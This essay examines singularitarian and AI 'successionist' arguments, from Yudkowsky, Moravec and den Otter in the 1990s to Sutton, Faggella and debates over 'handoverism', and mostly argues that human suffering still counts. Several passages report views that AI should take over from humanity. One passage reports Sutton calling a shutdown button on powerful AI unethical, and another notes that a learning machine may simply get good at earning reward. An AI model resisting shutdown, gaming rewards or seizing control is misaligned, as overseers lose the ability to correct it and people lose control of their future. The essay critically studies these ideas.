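Paul Hughes, who later boycotted the movement over its attitude to the poor, challenged Yudkowsky's priorities in December 1998. Hughes said he was 99.9 per cent certain of his own awareness and less certain of everything else, so he saw no sense in giving up his life for a singularity he might be wrong about.

Yudkowsky answered on 4 December that Hughes was confusing certainty with desire. He said he was surer that the Second World War had happened than that superintelligence was possible, but that people obviously preferred superintelligence. He put the chance of a singularity at between 30 and 80 per cent and said he would still want it at 30. He gave a 98 per cent probability that the singularity is a good thing, but only 40 per cent that human awareness is.

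Both figures assume that meaning and reality exist. Without that assumption, he gave the singularity about 92 per cent. This implies that he was about 94 per cent sure of the assumption (0.92 ÷ 0.98), which would lower his figure for human awareness from 40 to about 38 per cent. The 40 per cent does not mean that he thought human awareness was bad. Someone with no idea would say about 50, and the remaining 60 per cent covers awareness being worthless as well as its being harmful.

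Hughes replied two days later with an example from *Star Trek*. The Borg are a fictional species, part biological and part machine, who absorb other peoples by force into a single collective mind. Their technology is far ahead of ours, and Hughes thought they were plainly closer to a singularity. He asked whether Yudkowsky would join the Borg if they arrived that day or continue on his present path. Hughes said he would resist, and would rather become something like the Organians, another advanced species in the series, on his own terms. He reasoned that either future might be infinitely valuable, so he would choose the one that preserved his own awareness, the thing he was surest of.

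Hughes accepted that evolution and circumstance had produced his ethical standards, and that a more advanced species might have standards that completely contradicted them. He did not think this obliged him to give his up. He also objected to the 98 per cent figure for two reasons. He argued that an atomic bomb is more powerful than a firecracker but not necessarily better, and that "good" was too vague a word for the discussion.

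Yudkowsky could have answered that a mind, unlike a bomb, can question its own aims and change them. The Borg are a harder case for him because they can think. If great intelligence leads to good aims, then either the Borg are right to absorb everyone or their intelligence is too limited, and he would need a way to tell which. If he judged them by human standards, he would be relying on the evolved goals that he sets aside in his argument.

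### Would a greater mind care what it discovered?

In the fourth step, Yudkowsky assumed that a mind that discovered what is good would pursue it, but plenty of people don't. Den Otter told him in March 1999 that it hardly mattered whether morality was objective, since staying alive was always a good decision and at least left time to think about philosophy. Den Otter said he would ignore objective morality if it required him to die.

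Bostrom later called the general form of this doubt the orthogonality thesis. The name compares intelligence and final goals to two lines at right angles, because a point can move along one without moving along the other. Bostrom held that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. There are a few exceptions, since a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build.

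Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, is compatible with objective moral truth. A superintelligence might learn that cruelty is wrong and still have no motivation to avoid it. Bostrom also argued that minds with very different final goals would want many of the same means to them, such as resources. Knowledge is usually useful too, so a mind might study ethics closely to predict what people will do, without caring about acting ethically itself.

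The common definition of intelligence fits Bostrom's thesis well. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, discuss what this definition leaves out. Goertzel had long described intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, which would include reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He had come to see this as a limitation in how we think about intelligence. He has also suggested that a mind that develops in close contact with the rest of the universe is very unlikely to end up with such a pointless goal.

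That is a claim about likelihood, so Bostrom could accept it and still hold his thesis. Goertzel also did not precisely define what it means for a goal to be out of step with the universe. A goal of spreading and acquiring resources might be in step with the universe without helping anyone.

A more specific argument that superintelligence would be ethical is that human goals are too complicated to write out in full, so a machine would have to learn them. A mind that learns its final goals has to reason about them, and moral reasons might influence it at that stage. But reasoning about goals requires a standard for preferring one answer to another. If that standard is whatever its programmers reward, the machine may become very good at working out what earns a reward.

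A search for objective morality has the same difficulty. A program that searches for prime numbers can't identify one without a test for whether a number is prime. A program that searches for the meaning of life would also need a test, and its designers would have to choose that test using the human values they had hoped to do without.

The table shows how much depends on the fourth step.

| What matters for its own sake | New minds find out and act on it | New minds don't care | People relieve suffering instead |
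|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| An end to suffering | Success | Failure | Some success |
| Greater intelligence | Success | Success | Little or none |
| Something nobody has thought of | Success | Failure | Little or none |

Yudkowsky said that if anything matters, building more intelligent minds is worthwhile as long as they act on what they discover about it. If they don't care about what they discover, building them is worthwhile only if intelligence is valuable in itself, which nobody has shown.

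### Known pain and unknown goods

Even if the new minds might care, we would have to decide how much a search for an unknown good is worth compared with relieving pain that we already believe is bad. Suppose that spending a sum of money on pain relief would do 10 units of good if pain is bad, and that we are 90 per cent sure it is. The expected value of the relief is 9 units. Suppose that spending the same money on the search would instead raise by one percentage point the chance that a greater mind finds and brings about an unknown good worth 1,000 units. The expected value of the search is then 10 units, slightly more than that of the relief.

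But a greater mind might also bring about something terrible. If the money adds half a percentage point to the chance of an outcome worth −1,000, the search is worth only 5, and relief is worth more. These numbers are invented, and we cannot derive the real ones from the five steps. Someone could make the search worth more than relief by imagining an unknown good a million times larger, but she could just as easily imagine an unknown evil of the same size.

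Yudkowsky avoided this comparison by treating our objection to pain as unjustified. But he had shown only that evolution explains why we mind pain, which doesn't make us wrong to mind it. Evolution also explains why we notice real dangers such as cliffs. If evolved goals had no authority, as he claimed, neither would curiosity or the wish to have reasons for what we do, and he would have no reason to begin the search.

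It is also odd to say that we know nothing about what matters. A woman in labour does not need a theory of value to know that her pain is bad in some way. She might accept it for the sake of the child, and a greater mind might show her that other things matter more than she thought. But only a remarkable argument could convince her that the pain had not been bad at all.

### Is there an answer to find?

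In 1996, a correspondent told Yudkowsky that the phrase "self-justifying" was empty, because justification is a relation between two things, and if anything could justify itself then everything could. Yudkowsky answered that reference is also usually a relation between two things, but some sentences refer to themselves and most do not. His reply is fair, but it shows only that a self-justifying goal might make sense, not that one exists. His example of something self-justifying was the reason why anything exists at all, which is not a goal.

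Another list member had asked Yudkowsky whose life he was talking about, since the meaning of a chicken's life, to the person who eats it, is to be food. Yudkowsky replied that a self-justifying goal would not depend on anyone's point of view. But by February 1997, he suspected that people might have to engineer such a goal instead of discovering it. He wrote that scientists who study the universe or conscious experience can point to the thing they want to explain, but in ethics he had "nothing to point to". He thought engineering the goal would require explaining both why anything exists and why there is conscious experience.

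If someone has to create the meaning of life, a greater mind might create a different one from ours, and it is hard to see why people should prefer its version. A mathematician's superior skill at proving theorems gives her no advantage in deciding what the rest of us should want for dinner.

The first step of the argument also overlooks the possibility that nothing matters from the point of view of the universe, but many things matter to the creatures in it. "Taller" always means taller than something, and "meaningful" may likewise always mean meaningful to someone. If so, a child's fever matters to her and her parents, whatever we discover about the cosmos.

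This possibility undoes the cancellation in the second step. The branch where nothing matters objectively is no longer worth zero. Let W(A) be what an action is worth to the people and animals it affects in that branch:

EV(A) = p × V(A) + (1 − p) × W(A)

Suppose that building a greater mind is worth 10 if there is an objective good and 0 if there isn't, while relieving suffering is worth 4 if there is an objective good and 8 if there isn't. If *p* is the probability that there is an objective good, building the mind has an expected value of 10*p*, and relieving suffering has an expected value of 8 − 4*p*. Building the mind is then the better choice only if *p* is above about 0.57. Someone who doubts that there is any objective good should choose relief, so Yudkowsky could no longer say that such doubts make no difference.

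### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In November 1996 Yudkowsky told Freeman he was more certain that the Powers would be ethical than that the sun would rise the next day, and he took this to mean that people would survive. By September 1998 he had noticed that this belief was suspiciously close to what he wanted. He wrote in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that large chunks of *Staring into the Singularity* were wrong. He still thought the Powers would be ethical, but he no longer thought this ruled out their taking us apart for our atoms.

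Yudkowsky took longer to change his mind about how to build an AI. In the February 1999 exchange, Bostrom suggested giving superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value. He pointed out that if there was an objective morality, they would discover it and change their values anyway. Yudkowsky said he could accept Bostrom's proposal as the outcome of the debate but would prefer to give an AI no initial goals. He worried that it might go insane if a goal its programmers had imposed conflicted with one it had reached by reasoning.

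Bostrom suggests giving greater minds a concern for people from the start. This would do little harm if Yudkowsky was right about such minds, because they would correct it, and it might be our only protection if he was wrong. So even someone quite confident in the interim argument has a reason to build minds that begin by caring about suffering.

Yudkowsky later came to a similar view. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he treated benevolence as something that designers have to build. In his April 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles*, he wrote that he had once been sure that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical, and that its ethics would look like kindness and love to us. He now called the first claim "probably true" and the second "unknown".

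In January 2002 Yudkowsky was still sending people to his *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, a longer treatment for non-technical readers, but he warned one of them that it was "a bit obsolete". Later that month he proposed a different approach, which started from the idea that evolution had no deeper purpose but had accidentally produced creatures who look for a meaning of life instead of being content with the goals they were born with. He thought nobody could say what the meaning of life was, or even be sure that it had none, without understanding how that had happened, which made the question partly one about human psychology.

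Yudkowsky (2004) later proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI should then act where those wishes agree.

People would still rely on a greater mind to find out what to do, as in 1996, but that mind would be looking for a fact about human beings. Suffering therefore counts from the start, because the people who suffer want it to stop. The drawback, for anyone who still believes in an objective good, is that an AI of this kind would never act on any moral truth that human beings would reject however much they knew.

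Yudkowsky no longer thought there was such a truth. In 2008 he wrote a series of blog posts about the mistakes of his younger self, whom he called Eliezer1997. Right actions had seemed to him to have an indescribable rightness, which was a fact like any other. He had not tried to explain it because he didn't think a human being could. He had also told himself that if life was meaningless, nothing was right, including respecting what people wanted. His doubts began when he considered adding a fallback for that case, which he had cancelled out of his equation.

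### Later defenders

The old argument still has supporters. *Real meaning of life has been found*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends Yudkowsky's claim in the FAQ that an AI with no goals could reason its way to some. The post attributes his later rejection of the idea to irrational beliefs and invites people who agree with the post to work together. One reader replies by asking why a mind with no goals would carry out that reasoning at all. The reader adds that a mind with a goal might learn that another goal would be easier to achieve, but it would have no reason to switch.

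Yudkowsky (1999), in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, also answered more directly that humanity's role in the cosmos is to become or create its successors. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* similarly suggests that Elon Musk may have accidentally answered the question of the meaning of life when he described humanity as a "bootloader" for digital superintelligence, meaning the small program that starts up a larger one. This answer is bolder than the interim argument because it treats the question as settled before any greater mind has looked into it.

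A researcher who moved from AI to neuroscience, and was trying to simulate a worm's nervous system, called technological progress an intrinsic good. The researcher also denied that anyone could separate a superintelligence's abilities from its goals and direct them at an aim such as making paperclips. These two beliefs support each other. If great intelligence always brought sensible goals, there would be much less reason to worry about valuing progress for its own sake. Otherwise, progress includes more effective ways to pursue goals that harm people.

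In *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now*, another LessWrong discussion, a reader finds Yudkowsky's old conclusion logical and is puzzled that he is now terrified of the singularity he once recommended. One respondent guesses that Yudkowsky finds meaning where most people do, in love and joy, and that the point of humanity's survival was always a future with a lot of both.

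## The case that passing the world to greater minds is what matters

Hans Moravec thought that in the long run it hardly mattered what happened to people. In 1993 the cultural critic Mark Dery asked him how intelligent robots would affect society and the economy. In his reply, which Goertzel quotes, Moravec called the effects "largely irrelevant", because people were "going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He said that unhappy lives and horrible deaths had always been part of life on Earth, and that what really mattered was "what's left over".

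If he was right, a singularity that left suffering unchanged could still be a complete success.

### Moravec and the rocket

Moravec thought that human history mattered because it would produce robots, and that what happened to people afterwards did not matter. On this view, people are like the second stage of a rocket, which lifts the payload and then falls away. But unlike a rocket stage, people have feelings and were not built for that purpose.

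Moravec also asked whether it matters to us that the dinosaurs are extinct. He expected superintelligent robots to take just as little interest in us. When Dery said that he would not compare failed reptiles with people at the bottom of society, Moravec replied that he would.

The dinosaur example shows only that later minds may not care about earlier ones. No one today grieves for a Roman slave whose name is lost, but a whipping hurt him as much as it would hurt anyone now. If suffering mattered when it happened, later minds' indifference does not change that.

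Goertzel thought, without giving evidence, that Moravec was playing devil's advocate with Dery. Some of Moravec's other remarks support Goertzel's reading, because they suggest that Moravec did not think poverty irrelevant. In Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec said that factory owners did very well out of the early industrial revolution while their workers did terribly, and that society has to counter this actively whenever a few people control a new technology. Unions had once solved the problem by spreading the work among more people, but he thought that solution had "run out of steam".

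Moravec's books are gentler than the interview with Dery, but they end the same way. In *Mind Children* (1988), people benefit for a time from the work of their machine children, then the machines leave to seek their own fortunes and we, their aged parents, "silently fade away". In *Robot* (1999), he proposes taxing the robots' companies to give everyone a comfortable retirement. In *Hans Moravec*, a 1998 interview on his own website, he says that the first robots will start with our values, skills and dreams, but carry them in something other than DNA. He compares this to CDs replacing vinyl records, since "it is the tune that matters, not the platter."

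So Moravec probably cared how people would live during the next century and also believed it would make no difference in the end. He could have regarded hungry people in a world of brilliant robots as a failure of tax policy and still thought the robots just as worth building.

Moravec also found human beings disappointing. In Charles Platt's magazine profile *Superhumanism*, he complains that scientists live just long enough to start figuring things out before their brains deteriorate. He expected robots to match us by 2040 and then displace us, but he thought they would love us. Gwern (2026) says in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* that Moravec has been publicly silent for almost two decades, so he may have changed his mind.

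Dery did not accept the idea. His book *Escape Velocity* (1996) closes with an appraisal of Moravec and other posthumanists. *Countering cyber desire*, RealTime's review of the book, quotes his phrase for their outlook, "a theology of the ejector seat". An ejector seat saves only the pilot. But Dery could feel the attraction, and later asked what writer would not be seduced by a mind vast enough to hold all human knowledge.

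### The Shiva-Singularity

Yudkowsky came to a similar view by thinking about his own death. By September 1998, when he wrote *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he no longer assumed he would survive the singularity. He was willing to accept a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the whole human race as his only reward. Every earlier generation had died, he wrote, and humanity would certainly die too within a billion years. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater, giving meaning to all our dead ancestors".

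Unlike Moravec, he treated human extinction as a loss that something else might make up for. He also hoped that it would not happen.

Yudkowsky gave a fuller account in the principle he called Solidarity, where he described creating a greater intelligence as a natural stage in the life of any intelligent species. He thought that if humanity lasted another thousand years, someone would do it whatever safeguards were in place, and that in a million years evolution would do it on its own. Sooner or later, he argued, someone would build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He saw no point in leaving the choice to a later generation, because many people then alive would die of old age in the meantime, and he did not want to lose his four grandparents, who were all still living.

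He then considered the worst case, in which we somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity. He thought this "Shiva-Singularity", named after the Hindu god of destruction, might still be a goal all of humanity could share, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnology war. He ranked it well below Apotheosis, his hope of endless growth for everyone, and added that the best available action is not always a good one.

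The case includes two claims. The first is that if humanity is about to die anyway, leaving greater minds behind would be better than leaving nothing. Many people could accept that, provided the minds had good lives, since nobody gives anything up. The second is that dying out and leaving greater minds behind is worth aiming at even when we could live on for some time. This is much harder to defend, and Yudkowsky's comparison with old age doesn't support it. If people alive today have about 40 years left on average, killing all 8.2 billion of them at once would take some 330 billion years of life from them. People who die of old age have already had those years, and most of them leave children.

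His grandparents are an awkward example too. They give him a reason to hurry towards a singularity that saves them, but a Shiva-Singularity would kill them sooner.

Under Yudkowsky's principle of Globalism, a supporter who thought the singularity would exterminate humanity had to accept that she would die too. This rules out sacrificing other people while saving oneself, but it does not make the sacrifice fair, just as a pilot who deliberately crashes an airliner does not treat his passengers fairly by dying with them.

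### Den Otter's alternative

Den Otter replied to *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* about six hours after Yudkowsky posted it. Yudkowsky had written that we might not die at all, and den Otter pointed out that nobody could rely on that. He thought people could "command the future" by becoming superintelligent before anything else did. He believed only a handful of people understood what was coming and most of them were transhumanists, which gave transhumanists a huge advantage. He said they should follow the relevant technologies, acquire wealth "by any effective means" and set up a research facility. The facility would enhance human beings step by step and gradually move their minds into computers, instead of building AIs.

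Yudkowsky answered the next day that this was too slow. Enhancing a brain properly would take at least a decade, because it would have to start in infancy, and the world might not last that long. The first enhanced people would build AIs anyway, since designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one. On the transhumanists' advantage, he wrote, "We ain't got no money." He also trusted humans even less than he trusted AIs.

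Den Otter wanted greater minds to exist only if he could be one of them, so he rejected the idea that their worth doesn't depend on what humans gain. But his plan would have helped very few humans. A woman with malaria would have had to rely on the generosity of a small group of newly powerful transhumanists, which is not obviously safer than relying on the generosity of an AI.

His preference is still common. Torres (2026) says in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people in Silicon Valley who want posthumans to take over from our species reject replacement by AI. They want to become the posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres counts this as another form of support for human extinction. Whether it is depends partly on how many people get the chance to transform and what happens to those who refuse.

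### Will humanity end anyway?

Moravec and Yudkowsky's position can be set out in four steps:

1. Humanity will come to an end whatever we do.
2. If greater minds come out of human history, they give earlier lives a meaning that those lives would otherwise lack.
3. The worth of those minds does not depend on what humans receive.
4. So passing the world to them is worthwhile even if people gain nothing or die out.

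The first step is probably true if "humanity" means creatures much like us and we allow enough time. Moravec had another reason for believing it. Hanson quoted him in May 2000 as saying that "in the long run, survival requires change in directions not of your own choosing", because competitors and predators keep getting better. A species that stays the same eventually loses to one that changes. Even an immortal person would have to change until she was nothing like her present self.

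Gradual change is different from death, however. A woman of sixty may share almost no beliefs or tastes with the girl she was at six, but nobody thinks the girl was killed. If our descendants became greater minds over a million years, with each generation raising the next, humanity in its present form would end without anyone being killed.

The first step also gives no reason to hand over the world now. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued for a billion years, about 130 million billion more people would live before the end that Yudkowsky thought certain. Similarly, the fact that a healthy woman of thirty will be dead by 2100 is no reason for her to die today.

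Yudkowsky's remaining evidence was the Fermi paradox. If intelligent species are common and some of them spread through space, we should see signs of them, but we see none. He concluded that something mysterious happens to every species, even those that try hard to avoid it. But superintelligent successors should be easier to see than their makers, so the lack of signs is also evidence against a future in which greater minds fill the universe. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not think of any outcome that fitted the evidence.

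The greater minds may also die out and leave nothing behind. Yudkowsky wrote that the universe will become unliveable in a few hundred billion years unless some intelligence prevents it. Anyone who thinks the greater minds' existence would be worthwhile even if they died out must accept that something can matter without lasting forever. In that case, human lives can matter too, and Moravec was wrong to consider only what remains at the end.

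### Can successors give our ancestors' lives a meaning?

Later events can affect how well a person's life went. A woman who campaigned against slavery and died before abolition did not waste her efforts, because other people finished what she started. Yudkowsky seems to have had something like this in mind when he wrote of giving meaning to our dead ancestors.

But abolition was the campaigner's own goal. A medieval mother who buried four of her children wanted the others to live. She had never heard of superintelligence, and if she had, she might have prayed that nobody would build it. It would be strange to tell her that her life gained its meaning when a machine became superintelligent, and stranger if the machine then killed her last descendants.

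*The Silicon Man*, an essay in Arena Magazine, borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose we discovered that aliens had bred us for food. That would explain why we are here and what we are for, but hardly anyone would accept it as the meaning of life. The essay suggests that a satisfying answer has to be cosmic in scale, relevant to ordinary people and morally good. It argues that building superintelligence is a better answer than being food, partly because today's AI systems learn from human writing, so everything from great novels to stray online comments contributes to the new minds.

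This helps with relevance, but only for people who wrote something down, and most people who have ever lived could not write. The essay also allows that the successors may be indifferent to us and destroy everything we hold dear, so it has not shown that they would be good. It calls building them a bet that existence has a meaning, which greater minds might find. This is close to Yudkowsky's old interim argument and has the same weakness, since the minds might never look for a meaning.

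### What people receive and what they lose

The third step is true on any view that counts the welfare of minds other than our own. If the successors have wonderful lives, those lives are good for them even if people gain nothing. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because it also depends on what people lose. A hospital is valuable to its patients even if its builders never use it, but if fifty builders died because the owner would not pay for scaffolding, we would still count their deaths against the project.

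Moravec claimed that the robots' worth does not depend on us, and concluded that our unhappy lives do not count. A supporter of succession can accept the claim and reject the conclusion. She would then see human suffering as a harm that the worth of the new minds might outweigh, and she would have to ask how much they are worth.

### Greater in what way?

This case depends on what makes a successor "greater". Survival is a poor measure, since bacteria have lasted for more than three billion years. Complexity isn't much better, because one standard measure of it, the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a thing, gives random noise the highest score. Power also falls short, because it includes the ability to do harm.

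In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, the philosopher Andrés Vaccari (2019) says the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman is that the posthuman state would be more beneficial than the present one, and he questions whether we have good grounds for believing this. If "greater" means better off, our successors have to be conscious, because a machine that feels nothing cannot be better off than anyone, however clever it is.

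Some supporters of succession agree. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, hosts an interview series about what he calls a "worthy successor" to humanity. He titled his episode with the cosmologist Martin Rees *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. The "if" matters because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in machines, and a system trained on human writing will describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any.

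Conscious successors might also suffer. Moravec expected competition to continue for ever, and competition is a large part of why animals feel pain and fear. If he was right, the successors' world could contain the same kinds of unhappy lives and horrible deaths, but on a larger scale. If one per cent of a trillion minds were in agony, that would be ten billion, more than all the people alive today.

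Suppose there is an even chance that the successors are conscious. Suppose also that, if they are, their lives are as likely to be terrible as to be equally wonderful. The expected value of their welfare is then zero, however many of them there are, and the human losses still count. A supporter could reply that the successors would redesign themselves to be happy. That is plausible if they control their own design, but less so if they have to compete with minds that work harder because they are miserable.

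### Does the succession add anything?

Even if the successors are conscious, happy and brilliant, the earlier sum already includes most of what is good about them, as their welfare (N) and intelligence (K). The succession itself (T) has value only if something is left after we subtract those.

We can test whether the succession itself matters by comparing two histories. In one, humans build greater minds and then die out. In the other, an asteroid wipes out humans on the same day, and another species on a distant planet builds the same minds. Both histories have the same number of minds, with equal happiness and intelligence. If the first history is better, the succession has added value.

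Many people will feel that the first history is better. Its minds are a human achievement, and they may remember our languages and songs, which was Moravec's point about the tune. But an achievement is a human good, so someone who has already counted it under G should not count it again. The main remaining reason to prefer the first history is the thought that the minds are ours.

Many advocates of succession would find it difficult to argue that it matters whether the successors are our own. They usually argue that preferring our own species is a prejudice and that a mind's worth has nothing to do with where it came from. If so, it shouldn't matter which species the successors came from. Someone who cares that they are ours is showing the kind of family loyalty that leads other people to prefer human grandchildren.

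A person could still place some value on the succession for its own sake, as she might be pleased that people still sing a song her grandmother wrote. But it is hard to see why that would be enough to justify leaving a child with malaria untreated.

### Present-day advocates

The succession view now has supporters with far more influence than Moravec had. David A. Price called them "Cheerful Apocalyptics" in an October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length. In 2017 Larry Page, then the chief executive of Google's parent company, argued that digital life was the desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that people should let the best minds win. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Price that the few people who hold such beliefs are in "stations of great influence". Lanier had heard AI researchers say that having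 children makes people too attached to the human species.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a winner of the Turing Award, has made the most detailed public case. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking succession is inevitable. No government or organisation can make humanity act with a single purpose. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. They won't stop at the human level. And over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He concluded that either AIs or humans enhanced by AI will take over.

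The last reason is more convincing between species than within one. Humans control where chimpanzees can live, but physicists have never ruled the generals who use their weapons. Even if all four reasons are correct, they show what will happen, not whether it is good. Sutton accepts this and says the outcome could be good or bad.

Sutton thinks we should be proud of our part in passing the world to greater minds. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, life on planets and now designed beings. Plants, animals and people copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas an AI could understand its own design and change it. In a February talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urged people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

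Patel was less comfortable, since being our offspring doesn't guarantee that AIs will be good. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that anyone would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He thought we should try to give AIs sound values, as parents try to do for their children. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values we could all agree on, and warned against feeling entitled to a good future because "we are here first".

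That is a fair warning to a species that wants to run the universe forever. But a hungry child has a claim to food because she is hungry, whether or not she was here first.

Sutton differs from Moravec in what he says about people's wishes. He told Patel that any change should be voluntary, not imposed, and gave the bad state of the present world as a reason for being open to change. Human interests count for something with him, but they do not come first. He told Price that there is nothing "sacred about human DNA", and that if we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, our extinction would be OK. He has also argued, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He compares them to children, and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child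 who did the wrong thing. The comparison assumes that the systems have interests of their own. Even if they do, that would not rule out restraining them, since parents restrain a child who is attacking his sister.

Unlike Moravec, Faggella requires that a successor be worthy of taking over. In *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, another episode of his series, he says he is looking for the kinds of intelligence that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Shapiro, a former believer who now disagrees, describes Faggella's central idea of "potentia" as something like the spark of life in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). He says Faggella thinks people are morally obliged to create a species better than their own and then make way for it. On this account, human suffering matters, but a being with more potentia matters more. Faggella's view would be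 much closer to the relief view if a successor had to treat people well to be worthy.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted under the name Beff Jezos, helped found the effective accelerationism movement. In its statement of principles, published in 2022, he and a pseudonymous co-author professed no particular loyalty to biological life. They expected intelligence and consciousness to move into machines to reach the stars, and favoured whatever helps civilisation find and use more energy. By that standard, hunger counts against a civilisation only if it slows growth. Moravec, by contrast, mentioned unhappy lives before dismissing them. But many accelerationists expect growth to make people richer, so they need not be indifferent to poverty.

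Elon Musk has become more positive about the idea. In 2014 he hoped that humanity was not just the "bootloader" for digital superintelligence. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition" for a biological bootloader (Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*), but he did not say what would happen to humanity.

### In defence of human continuity

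People who oppose succession want to protect different things. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* proposes a "Shakespeare test" of whether a future civilisation could still appreciate Shakespeare's plays. If it couldn't, families, lovers and enemies must have changed so much that he has nothing to say about them, which the essay calls a horror. The test detects a break with human life, but it doesn't measure suffering. The world of 1606 would pass even though many children died before they grew up, while a civilisation of contented minds who found *King Lear* baffling would fail.

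Others care most about who makes the decisions. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, thinks we are nearing a point where key decisions across the world could pass from humans to machines. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory, who expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than his worst fear, that everyone would die.

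His view was far from Moravec's. He wanted people to survive and be well treated, and he was resigned to losing control because he saw no other way to get that. A benevolent ruler of this kind might end malaria. Teslo objects that even the optimistic plans leave people little room to determine their own future.

Sutton would reply that most people have little control now, since they have no influence over atomic weapons or even their own governments. That is true of a mother in a South Sudanese village. But her lack of power is a reason to give her more, and taking power from everyone else would not help her.

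In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) uses "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control. He cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of people in AI safety support this, and says it is extremely unpopular with the public. Amodei said in late November 2026 that neither he nor Anthropic supports a handover. Williams doubts him, arguing that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports one, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit.

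If Williams is right about public opinion, Sutton's condition that the change be voluntary is hard to meet, because most people would refuse. Letting each person decide for herself wouldn't solve this, since nobody can individually opt out of a change in who runs the world.

Another objection is that people should wait before handing the world to machines. One reader of Jan Kulveit's *The memetics of AI successionism*, which is about why successionist ideas spread, condensed the case against them into slogans, including "Let our children decide AI" and "The AI you want isn't the AI you'll get". If people keep control of the world, they can still hand it over in a hundred years, when they may know whether machines are conscious and whether their lives are good. If they hand it over now and that turns out to be a mistake, they probably can't get it back. Even someone who shares Moravec's hopes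 therefore has a reason to wait. Sutton would answer that no one can make everybody else wait.

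## Feeding people now or hastening the singularity

Anyone who wants a singularity has to decide what to do about hungry people in the meantime. In April 2001, members of the Extropians' mailing list argued for three days over whether transhumanists should put their money into schools for the poor or into building AI sooner.

### Schools or AI

The argument began in a thread about an American bill to ban human cloning. A list member had complained that transhumanists did their own cause more harm than any opponent could, because they did not live up to their principles. On the morning of 28 April, Goertzel replied that the best way to promote transhumanism was to help people who were worse off. He imagined a Transhumanist Foundation that would teach science, philosophy and computing in American inner cities and in the third world. He noted that sponsoring a school in Cambodia cost about $14,000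 and that the Brazilian government was backing a $400 computer for ordinary people. He said his "ulterior motive" was that he thought helping the poor was good in itself.

Brian Atkins (2001) replied four hours later in *Maximizing results of efforts*. He said Goertzel meant well, but the same money would do far more if spent on accelerating the singularity. He asked why Bill Gates should spend $2 billion on people in Africa, who would need more money in ten years, when he could fund an event that would end such problems forever. Atkins saw "infinitely more bang-for-your-buck" in the singularity, and said this was why the Singularity Institute was a charity and not a company.

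Donors do have to repeat some kinds of aid, such as mosquito nets, which wear out in about three years. But a vaccinated child usually stays protected, and Gates's foundation had recently pledged $750 million to start Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. With money from many other donors, Gavi has since helped vaccinate more than a billion children, which it estimates has prevented about 20 million deaths. Companies have since spent several hundred times $2 billion on AI, and people in Africa still need malaria drugs.

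Goertzel thought it silly to be so certain that a singularity would end such problems. If it took 30 years to arrive, he said, educating the poor in the meantime could do a lot of good. A child who started school at six that year was 31 by the end of 2026. He added that Gates was spending his money on neither the poor nor the singularity. Yudkowsky asked what on Earth he was talking about and pointed him to the Gates Foundation's website.

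Yudkowsky's main answer was that the next dollar would do more good if it went to the singularity than to feeding people now. He said that donors spent "literally tens of thousands of times" as much on immediate aid as on direct efforts to bring about the singularity. The first money given to a good project usually achieves the most, because it pays for the most useful work, and Yudkowsky thought the singularity was still at this stage, which he called "the Point of Enormous Leverage". He compared taking money from the singularity to give to CARE, an international aid charity, to eating "the most valuable seed grain on the entire planet". He wanted the world to divide its charity between the singularity and everyday aid roughly as a large technology company divides its budget between research and daily operations.

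This is a sensible way to choose between charities, but a project with a small budget is worth funding only if extra money would bring its goal closer. Research on perpetual motion gets almost no money, and more wouldn't help. In 2001 nobody knew how to build a mind greater than a human one. A large budget also doesn't show that more money would do little. Donors had spent billions on child health by then, yet about ten million children under five were still dying every year, many because they lacked a cheap vaccine or a packet of salts and sugar to treat diarrhoea.

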